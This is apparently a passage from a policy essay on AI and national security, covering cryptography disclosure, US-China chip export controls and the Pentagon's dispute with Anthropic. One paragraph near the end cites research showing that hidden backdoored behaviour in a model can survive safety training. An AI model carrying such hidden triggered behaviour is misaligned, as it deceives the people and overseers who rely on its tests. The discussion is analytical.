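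The request is reasonable because publishing a method for breaking a widely used code could expose millions of systems before anyone could repair them. But the NSA both protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones, so it can gain from a weakness that remains secret. It played both roles in the 1970s, when it helped IBM with the Data Encryption Standard, which banks later used around the world. The cipher could resist a form of attack that academics did not publish until about 1990, and IBM kept its knowledge of that attack secret at the agency's request. The NSA also persuaded IBM to accept a shorter key, which made the cipher easier to break by trying every possible key. At the time, the public could not tell which of these choices made it safer.

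OpenAI and Anthropic replied on 5 December in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They did not announce a pause. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. The companies have competing interests. They want to continue valuable research and keep the government's trust, and a reputation for breaking codes could attract some customers and frighten others. To their credit, they had reported the weaknesses to the government themselves.

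The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who shared the 2012 Turing Award, objects to slowing the research in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She supports careful disclosure but argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She also has a stake, as a researcher in the field and a co-founder of an encryption company. But her argument fits the history of AI, since rivals soon matched both GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview.

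A pause at two American companies would therefore give engineers limited time. It would protect the public if they used that time to replace the weak systems, which they can do only if someone tells them which systems are weak. Because the NSA also gathers intelligence, it has a reason to delay telling them, so it should not decide alone when to do so.

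## Rivalry with China and the dispute over chip exports

If two American companies paused their cryptography research, a Chinese laboratory might find the same weaknesses a few months later. Many people in Washington think about all advanced AI in this way. They see finishing second as the catastrophe, because the winner could gain lasting military and economic power over everyone else. Almost any policy can be presented as a way to win, and between 2024 and December 2026, companies with opposing interests used this argument to ask for opposite policies, above all on whether Nvidia should sell advanced chips to China.

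### "Situational Awareness" and the Manhattan Project

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI until the company dismissed him in April 2024. Two months later he published a 165-page essay, "Situational Awareness". He estimated that developers were roughly tripling the computing power they used for training each year, and that better algorithms added a similar gain, for a combined improvement of about tenfold a year. If that continued, he argued, models could do the work of AI researchers by about 2027. Millions of copies might then compress a decade of research into a year, and the state that controlled them could overpower its rivals.

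Aschenbrenner thought American laboratories guarded their secrets so badly that China would steal them. He expected the US government to take over AI development by 2027 or 2028, and thought it should. He also thought a long lead over China would help with safety, because a lead of a year or two, unlike one of two months, would let the United States spend perhaps six extra months on making a superintelligent system obey.

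He had a financial stake in this forecast. The essay's website disclosed that he had founded an investment firm focused on advanced AI, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported that it managed more than $1.5 billion by mid-2025. The firm backed companies such as chipmakers and power suppliers, which would gain from the build-up he recommended. But his worry seems to have come before the firm, since by his own account he warned OpenAI's board about Chinese espionage in 2023.

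In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to study the security effects of trade with China, made a similar proposal. It asked Congress to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, for "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence. The money would go to leading AI, cloud and data centre companies under long contracts. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, also advised the head of Palantir, a defence software company, and told Reuters that the government should speed up permits for data centres. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the commission offered very little evidence that China had such a programme.

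In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones. DeepSeek said the final training run for the underlying model cost $5.6 million, a figure that excluded research, failed experiments and the purchase of chips. On 27 January, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company.

The release probably did more for the race framing than either document, because the rival was now a specific company with a product. It did not settle the dispute over chip controls. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that the release made controls more important, since DeepSeek would have gone further with more chips. Opponents answered that DeepSeek had succeeded despite the controls. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money, which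 supports Amodei's argument. But DeepSeek had trained the model on H800 chips, which Nvidia sold to China legally until the rules changed in 2023, so its success is weak evidence of how well a stricter ban would work.

### What the companies asked the White House for

In February 2025 the White House asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all invoked China in their replies. Nvidia had attacked a new export rule in January.

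| Company | Business interest | Argument about China | Main requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sold closed models; newspapers and authors were suing it | Chinese developers can train on any data they like | Relief from state AI laws; freedom to train on copyrighted work; promotion of American AI abroad |
| Anthropic | Sold closed models in competition with Chinese ones | Chips, both legal and smuggled, help China catch up | Tighter chip controls; government tests of models; 50 gigawatts of new power by 2027 |
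| Google | Sold models and cloud computing | Badly designed controls weaken American suppliers | Copyright exceptions; federal rules in place of state ones; lighter export rules for cloud companies |
| Meta | Released its models openly | The world will build on Chinese open models if American ones are not available | No limits on open models; a declaration that training is fair use |
| Nvidia | Sold chips worldwide | Foreign buyers will turn to Chinese suppliers | Withdrawal of the worldwide licensing rule |

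Each company's main requests suited its business. OpenAI's copyright argument was the most dramatic. It warned that if Chinese developers had free access to data and American ones did not, "the race for AI is effectively over". Paying for data would certainly have raised OpenAI's costs. But in September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books, and it stayed among the leading developers. (That settlement covered how Anthropic had obtained the books. The judge had already found that training on lawfully acquired ones was fair use.)

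Meta's argument was awkward because Reuters had reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military tool on an early Llama model. Openness had therefore helped China too. Meta could still reply that China had strong open models of its own by then.

Anthropic's request would have hurt its Chinese competitors at little direct cost to itself. But the company also asked for government testing of AI models, including its own. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies under majority Chinese ownership, and an executive told the *Financial Times* that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Giving up that revenue is better evidence than the submission that Anthropic believed its own case, though the company also gained goodwill in Washington.

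The finished plan, "Winning the Race", appeared in July 2025. It included support for open models, faster permits for data centres, an instruction that agencies consider a state's AI laws when awarding some federal money, and a proposal to check the location of exported chips. It did not address copyright. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could each find in the plan something they had asked for, as one would expect when the race framing fits so many requests.

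### Four years of chip controls

Chips became the centre of the dispute because a government can count them and, in principle, stop them at a border. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes the export rules, has set limits on chip performance, and Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips that fall just under them.

| Date | Decision | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
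| October 2022 | BIS barred sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100 to China | Nvidia made the A800 and H800, with slower connections between chips |
| October 2023 | BIS barred those too | Nvidia made the much weaker H20 |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule set up worldwide licensing in tiers and controlled some model weights | The Trump administration said in May that it would not enforce the rule |
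| April 2025 | The administration halted H20 sales to China | It reversed the decision in July, and in August asked for 15 per cent of the revenue |
| December 2025 | President Trump allowed sales of the H200, with 25 per cent going to the government | China admitted few of them, and Nvidia stopped shipping |
| November 2026 | BIS restricted chips for foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies | The rule is in force, and BIS is taking comments until January 2027 |

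*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes a long-term trend towards tighter control, "albeit in fits and starts". That description fits 2022 to 2024 but fits 2025 less well. Industry and allied governments had protested against the Diffusion Rule, which would have limited sales to most of the world, and Nvidia had called it misguided. Trump reversed the halt on H20 sales to China within three months (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, 2025). During those months Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly on H20 stock it could not sell.

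The payments are hard to reconcile with the stated danger, because a chip that threatens national security is no safer when the Treasury gets a share of the price. Officials could answer that they had judged the H20 too weak to pose a threat, but that is less convincing for the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power.

Officials also seem to have wanted the H200 sales to go ahead. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed staff to approve the sales faster. In July 2026 Kessler told a House committee that exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Beijing was also holding up the chips, so both reports can be true.

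Under earlier rules, Chinese companies could not buy the best chips but could rent them in Malaysia. Under the November 2026 rule, a data centre needs a licence for advanced chips if it provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". BIS calculates this by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. For an H100 that is about 989 × 16, or 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Running all year at 40 per cent of their top speed, these would perform just under 10²⁵ operations, about the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Chinese companies can therefore still rent enough computing power at a given site to train one fairly large model a year.

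The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts many American-owned buyers, and it formally ends most of the Diffusion Rule. In its announcement, BIS (2026) called the chips "super intelligence" technology, although they also run ordinary chatbots, and said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) opens with a comment on this from a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

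Rivalry inside the government probably explains that unusual sentence. The week before, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said the Commerce Department was late to restrict a suspected smuggler. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that Trump suggested the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. The president published the rule the day he left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping. Trade talks shaped the timing of these controls at least as much as any new finding about the danger did.

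### Nvidia's argument and its money

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also appeals to national security. He argues that Chinese developers who use American chips stay dependent on American technology, while a ban sends their business to Huawei, which uses the revenue to fund its research. In April 2026 he said that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Anthropic also wants to preserve an American lead, but concludes that every chip sold to China shortens it.

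The figures support part of what Huang says. *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) puts Nvidia's share of China's AI accelerator market at 55 per cent in 2025, down from about 95 per cent in 2022, and Chinese makers' share at 41 per cent. The controls are one likely cause. But Beijing had been subsidising its own chipmakers since long before 2022, and in 2025 it discouraged companies from buying the H20 even when Washington allowed it. Without the controls, Chinese firms would probably still have gained market share, but more slowly.

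Nvidia's direct sales to China are smaller than the argument over them suggests. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in the third quarter of its 2027 financial year and then left such sales out of its forecast, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). That was about 2 per cent of the $115.8 billion in total revenue Nvidia reported for the quarter. The remote access rule could cost far more. Technopolis News reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the rule would cut Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, which is 10 to 14 per cent of that revenue at the latest quarter's pace. Nvidia says that demand elsewhere will make up the loss, in which case an American ban would cost the company less than its lobbying implies.

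Nvidia has also been wrong, or at least too confident, about smuggling. In 2025, Anthropic described cases of people hiding chips in false baby bumps and among live lobsters. Nvidia accused it of telling "tall tales", and Huang said there was no evidence that AI chips were being diverted. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that he told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law and, according to CBS News' *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), denied that it had knowingly sold to firms that diverted chips.

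### A scandal and three bills

In 2025 Congress considered the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. Its supporters argued that it would protect national security. *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) attributes the act's failure to a lobbying campaign that Nvidia led and the White House backed. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that Nvidia and its competitor AMD tried again in 2026 to remove export measures from the annual defence bill.

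On 12 November Jensen Huang resigned after admitting to an affair with Alice Huang, a former executive of the Singapore company Megaspeed. US authorities suspect Megaspeed of moving Nvidia chips to China and suspect her of spying. Beijing denies that she is a spy, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang on 23 November after Trump assured it that he was not a security risk, as Nash (2026) recounts in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties*.

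Lawmakers were already pressing for several export bills, which The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) describes. By 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to put three of them into the defence bill:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips, one generation newer than the H200, to China for at least 18 months, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.
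- The Chip Security Act would make companies track where their advanced chips are.
- The Match Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment.

The arguments for these measures had hardly changed since 2025. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, said at the hearing that "our national security was jeopardized", and Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, accused Huang of putting profits first (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). But Nvidia now looked untrustworthy, and its friends in the White House were on the defensive. Both sides could invoke national security throughout, so that framing cannot alone explain why Nvidia won in 2025 and was losing a year later.

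### Does rivalry make the common danger worse?

The dispute over chip exports leaves out the more basic objection that treating AI as a contest between nations makes disaster more likely for everyone. The main academic source for this objection is Nathan Sears's 2023 thesis, which bases its account of failed macrosecuritisation on ten dangers to humanity, from atomic weapons to biodiversity loss. According to Sears, great-power rivalry usually prevented joint action.

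The atomic bomb is the classic case. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control atomic energy and offered to give up its bombs once inspections were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Each government feared the other's weapons more than it feared a world with many such weapons, and the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949.

Critics of "Situational Awareness" apply this to AI. They say that Aschenbrenner helps to bring about a race by presenting it as inevitable, because a Chinese official who reads of an American plan for military supremacy has reason to start a rival programme. They add that he dismisses a pause too quickly, and that a state about to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack first. Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang similarly warned in March 2025 that an American Manhattan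 Project would invite Chinese sabotage. Two months earlier, Wang's company Scale AI had told Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement that America must win "the AI war".

Critics also doubt that a government would use its lead to work on safety. The original Manhattan Project began out of fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb. By late 1944 the Allies had good evidence that Germany was nowhere near building one, but the work continued. The physicist Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist known to have left the project because of that evidence.

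Supporters of the race reply that if one side holds back, the other will take the lead. The history of biological weapons supports their argument. President Nixon renounced such weapons in 1969, and a treaty followed in 1972. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The deception did little strategic harm to the United States, but only because the country still had nuclear weapons. If superintelligence is as decisive as Aschenbrenner believes, a country whose rival cheated would have nothing comparable to fall back on.

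Sears's evidence also has limits. Intense rivalry could cause both the nationalist language and the failure to cooperate, in which case changing the language would achieve little. Sears's definition of failed macrosecuritisation is partly circular, because it includes failing to deal with the danger. Ten cases, several of them overlapping, are too few to separate these explanations.

A small calculation shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose both countries could hold back, and call the value of that outcome zero. A country that races alone gains *V* if it keeps control of its AI and loses *L* if it does not, and the chance of losing control is *p*. Racing is better than mutual restraint only if

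(1 − *p*) × *V* > *p* × *L*, or equivalently *p* < *V* / (*V* + *L*).

If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, racing makes sense only when *p*, the chance of losing control, is below 10 per cent. Above that, each country would rather hold back if it trusts the other to do the same. That trust depends on being able to check what the other is doing, which is easier for large data centres than for algorithms. Aschenbrenner expects a long lead to keep *p* low, while critics expect racing to raise it, but neither side has a reliable way to measure it.

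### What China is doing

Much therefore depends on whether China is racing. Those who think so cite its 2017 national plan, which aims to make the country the world's main centre for AI innovation by 2030, and its policy of using civilian technology in the armed forces. Liang has said that DeepSeek's goal is artificial general intelligence. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of having been trained on banned Nvidia Blackwell chips. In the British AI Security Institute's hacking tests, open Chinese models were well under a year behind closed ones. If the gap is similar in other fields, the United States would probably lose its lead by pausing for a year.

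These facts show that China has ambitious companies and a government that wants AI, but not that the state has a programme to build superintelligence. No one has published good evidence of one. The government's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 is mostly about using AI in industry, science and public services, with a target of 70 per cent adoption in key sectors by 2027. China also signed the Bletchley declaration, and in November 2024 Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. These commitments are weak evidence of restraint, because they are easy to make and a secret programme would be hard to detect.

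China's treatment of American chips is more informative, because Beijing gave up some computing power. A government racing to superintelligence should have taken every H200 it could get. Instead, Beijing let the first deliveries in only under case-by-case import licences, as James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. James puts the American-approved allowance for ByteDance and Tencent at up to 100,000 chips each, most of which they had to keep outside the mainland. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry. That suggests Beijing is more interested in long-term self-sufficiency than in winning by 2027. But it also let its companies use the chips abroad, so it gave up less computing power than the import limits alone would suggest.

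Beijing also chooses its framing to suit its interests. When Congress moved to restrict chips in July 2026, Beijing condemned the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). A few weeks later, Beijing was itself limiting imports of the same kind of chip.

### Evidence in public comments

Companies can also try to shape a federal rule by writing to the agency responsible, which usually has to consider the comments it receives. Some scholars fear "information capture", in which firms overwhelm regulators with technical material that only they can produce. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 2,664 comments on 40 federal consultations about AI. They drew partly on comments posted by NITRD, the federal office that handled the replies on the AI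 Action Plan.

The team used a language model to find every citation in each comment, checked its accuracy against a hand-labelled sample, and sorted the sources into research, legal texts, government documents and websites. It then compared types of commenter while holding comment length constant. A business comment of typical length contained about four citations. The table shows how many citations other types of commenter made for every one made by a business.

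| Commenter | Citations relative to a business comment of equal length |
|---|---|
| Universities | 2.40 |
| Civil society groups | 2.32 |
| Government bodies | 2.15 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 |
| Individuals | 0.62 |

Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Businesses were no more likely than other groups to cite their own work. About half of their comments did so, and the differences between groups disappeared once Tran and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. Within each group, a few organisations accounted for most self-citation. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture.

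The conclusion holds for comments of equal length, but information capture works through volume, so controlling for length removes part of what the theory describes. By the study's estimate, doubling a comment's length multiplies its citations by about 2.4, so a business could match a university by writing twice as much. Businesses also submitted more comments than any other group, with 709. Trade associations, which often speak for the same firms, cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses did, so companies may leave legal citations to them.

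Citations are an incomplete measure of information too. A chipmaker can give an agency unpublished figures about its own products that nobody else can check, and the citation count would not include them. The team also left out attachments shorter than two pages and reports that commenters attached as supplements.

Above all, the study does not measure whether agencies changed anything in response, or what companies told officials in private. It can therefore miss much of how chip policy is decided. Huang and Trump worked out the H200 arrangement between themselves, and the remote access rule took effect two months before its comment period was due to close.

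## Military contracts and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US government decided where Nvidia could sell its chips, and it has another kind of power over AI developers because it buys their models. Unlike an ordinary customer, a government that dislikes a supplier's terms can ban the supplier or force it to sell to the government. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to do one or the other to Anthropic, and the lawsuits that followed produced an unusually detailed record of how each side described the danger.

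### How the armed forces became customers

In January 2024, OpenAI removed its ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy, though it still forbade customers to use its models to develop weapons or harm people. It said it wanted to allow work such as a cybersecurity project with the Pentagon's research agency. In 2018, after employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that breached international norms. It dropped both promises in February 2025, and two senior executives justified the new policy by arguing that democracies should lead in AI, a version of the race argument.

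Anthropic began making exceptions for selected government agencies in June 2024, at first for work such as analysing foreign intelligence. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that by January 2026 Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon also permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection.

| Company | Change of rules | Defence work that followed |
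|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | January 2024 | Anti-drone partnership with the weapons maker Anduril, December 2024; Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, June 2025 |
| Anthropic | June 2024, with later extensions | Access for defence and intelligence agencies through Palantir and Amazon, November 2024; up to $200 million over two years, July 2025 |
| Google | February 2025 | Up to $200 million, July 2025 |

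Musk's xAI also received a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on records that The Intercept sued to obtain and describes close relations between the Pentagon and all four companies.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each relaxed their rules months before winning Pentagon contracts, as one would expect if they were preparing to sell to the military. But each contract was worth at most $200 million, which was small compared with the companies' other revenue. They probably cared more about later contracts and good relations with the government.

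### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Anthropic's model Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon wanted a new contract term letting it and its contractors use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services.

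Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued by email over draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons mainly on technical grounds. Anthropic's tests and knowledge of its own training methods suggested that Claude could not yet do the job reliably, and a mistake could kill people. He objected to surveillance because the law did not account for what AI had made possible. For example, American agencies can buy location records and other personal data from brokers, and a model could combine them into profiles of millions of people, which no staff of human analysts could do.

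Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's undisputed account, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, then gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers who might sabotage government systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. The first threat implied that Claude endangered the armed forces, and the second that they could not do without it. Both could be true if depending on Claude was itself the danger, but that would not explain why Hegseth thought either measure would be suitable.

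Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments that relied on it up to six months to do so. Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. Read literally, the ban covered Amazon and Google, which sell services to the Pentagon and rent Anthropic much of its computing power. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. The following morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

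In *Our agreement with The Department of War* (the Pentagon's new name), OpenAI said that it had meanwhile agreed, on 27 February, to supply models for classified systems and had asked the Pentagon to offer other AI companies the same terms. OpenAI accepted use of its models for all lawful purposes. It also said that the agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, by citing existing law and Pentagon policy and by relying on technical safeguards that OpenAI would run itself. After criticism, it added more explicit wording on surveillance within days.

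In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". His company had just lost business to OpenAI, so he was not a neutral judge. If OpenAI's description of its safeguards was accurate, the Pentagon had agreed to much of what it refused Anthropic. But OpenAI's limits depended largely on what the law and the Pentagon's own policy required, while Anthropic wanted limits that would apply even to uses the law allowed.

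### Who decides what is lawful and safe

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington appeal. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but should not become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic. If the few companies able to build such AI models all adopted the same limits on their use, their executives would in effect set national policy on autonomous weapons.

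Michael's more concrete reason was that an officer facing incoming missiles could not wait for someone at Anthropic to answer the phone. He told the court that at a meeting in December 2025, the company's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call in real time to ask for an exception to one of Anthropic's limits.

Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon, rather than private companies, makes military decisions, and said it had never objected to a particular operation. It claimed only the right to say which uses its product was fit for, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The limits were contractual, and Anthropic could neither see how the Pentagon used Claude nor switch it off.

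The law on autonomous weapons is also less settled than the government's argument about "lawful" use suggests. No American statute bans weapons that choose their own targets. The Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the department can rewrite it. Congress had therefore made no decision on autonomous weapons for Anthropic to override.

The government's case is strong against a supplier that wants to approve operations one by one, but weaker against one that states its limits in advance and offers to leave. It justifies ending the contract, which Anthropic never disputed, but it doesn't explain why a company that makes boots for the army should stop using Claude for unrelated work, such as answering customers' emails.

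The two sides also treated different things as security matters, and neither side's case depended on AI causing human extinction. The Pentagon saw its supplier as the danger. In his memorandum of 2 March, the only analysis behind the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and called the company a "hostile party". Anthropic was concerned about unreliable weapons and a government with too much power over its own citizens. Amodei had warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism" in a January essay.

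One of the Pentagon's fears, familiar to AI safety researchers, is that a developer could train hidden behaviour into a new version of a model and that tests might miss it. Anthropic's own researchers had shown in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that standard safety training can fail to remove such behaviour. But any developer could do this, and the government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

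### One dispute, two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws, and Congress had assigned challenges under one of them to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March and ruled on them in August. The appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation before it. It considered the financial harm to one company "relatively contained" compared with the harm of judges managing military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The D.C. Circuit's final ruling, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), favored the Pentagon by two votes to one.

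| | Northern California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk under the law | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Was Anthropic such a risk? | No, because nothing suggested that it would sabotage Claude | Yes, because its built-in restrictions might stop Claude from working as the Pentagon needed |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
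| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No | Yes, after the decision |
| Result | Designation, government-wide ban and contractor boycott all unlawful | Designation stands |

The wording of the two laws explains part of the difference, since a domestic supplier fits the term "person" more easily than "adversary". But the judges also drew different conclusions about motive from the same dates.

Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the majority opinion, in which Judge Gregory Katsas pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding. The Pentagon still gave it a contract, and kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay. It designated Anthropic a supply chain risk only when the company refused the term.

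Lin noted that the two restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon granted Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. No government record mentioned a supply chain risk until Michael's memorandum, written one business day after Hegseth announced the outcome. Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He was also negotiating the contract at the time, and the Pentagon's regulations assign such assessments to a different official. On 17 March he told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but a week later he wrote only about the risk from future versions.

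Both accounts of the motive are probably partly right. The refusal mattered, because Hegseth would be unlikely to have designated a company that had signed. But an official worried only about sabotage would have had no reason to count newspaper interviews as evidence of it. The third appeals judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, concluded that the law did not authorise the designation. At the hearing in May she had called it "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Her colleagues worried more that the model was unpredictable, but that concern would apply equally to its replacement.

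Fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic in Washington. Their signatories included the CCIA, the trade association that had lobbied against parts of the EU's AI Act, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Some signatories competed with Anthropic, but they had reason to fear similar treatment.

### The cost of refusing

The appeals ruling let the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) had already described a fast-tracked move to other suppliers. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposed American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To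 Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree, because since 2018 it had reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive. The case was still open at the start of December.

Anthropic's refusal is good evidence that it believed what it said, because Hegseth had named the penalty two days earlier. The company estimated that the full measures would cost it at least half of its Pentagon-related revenue, and several billion dollars of total revenue in 2026. Anthropic made that estimate while seeking a court order, and the government replied that the company's revenue had grown in the spring. Lin gave that reply little weight because she had suspended most of the measures in March. The refusal probably cost Anthropic much less than it feared and may have won it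 some customers, but the company could not have counted on that in February.

The dispute is also hard to reconcile with the claim that warnings about AI risk are advertising, because Anthropic was telling a wealthy customer that its product was too unreliable for a job the customer might want done.

The government was less consistent. In April, while one designation was in force, news reports said that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model. White House officials were discussing further collaboration the same month. The government may have judged that Mythos was worth the risk, but its lawyers gave Lin no evidence that it had.

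### What safety engineers mean by "safe"

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about who should decide whether a model is reliable enough for war. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that the AI industry should not make this decision and has lowered the standard models must meet. Both work at AI Now, the group that criticised the British institute's turn to security. They accuse AI developers and safety organisations of "safety revisionism", by which they mean borrowing terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" from older fields, changing their meaning, and using them to make untested military systems look acceptable.

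In traditional safety engineering, a public authority first decides how much harm people should have to tolerate from a technology. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found the field after working on the Manhattan Project, suggested that nuclear power should not expose anyone to more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year. Starr thought that in a democracy, engineers should measure the risk, and elected representatives and regulators should decide whether to accept it.

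Engineers then turn the tolerable harm into a maximum failure rate for a particular device in a particular setting. Suppose pressure in a chemical tank rises dangerously once a year, and the regulator will tolerate one explosion in 5,000 years. The safety valve may then fail at most once in every 5,000 times it is needed, a failure rate of 0.02 per cent. Industry sorts such requirements into four safety integrity levels, and this valve would need level 3.

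Testing gives an idea of how demanding the levels are. If a device passes *n* independent tests without a failure, an engineer can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below *p* once

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or roughly *n* ≥ 3/*p*.

The last column applies this to the highest failure rate that each level allows.

| Level | Chance of failure when needed | Reduction in risk | Tests without a failure |
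|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 times | About 30 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 times | About 300 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 times | About 3,000 |
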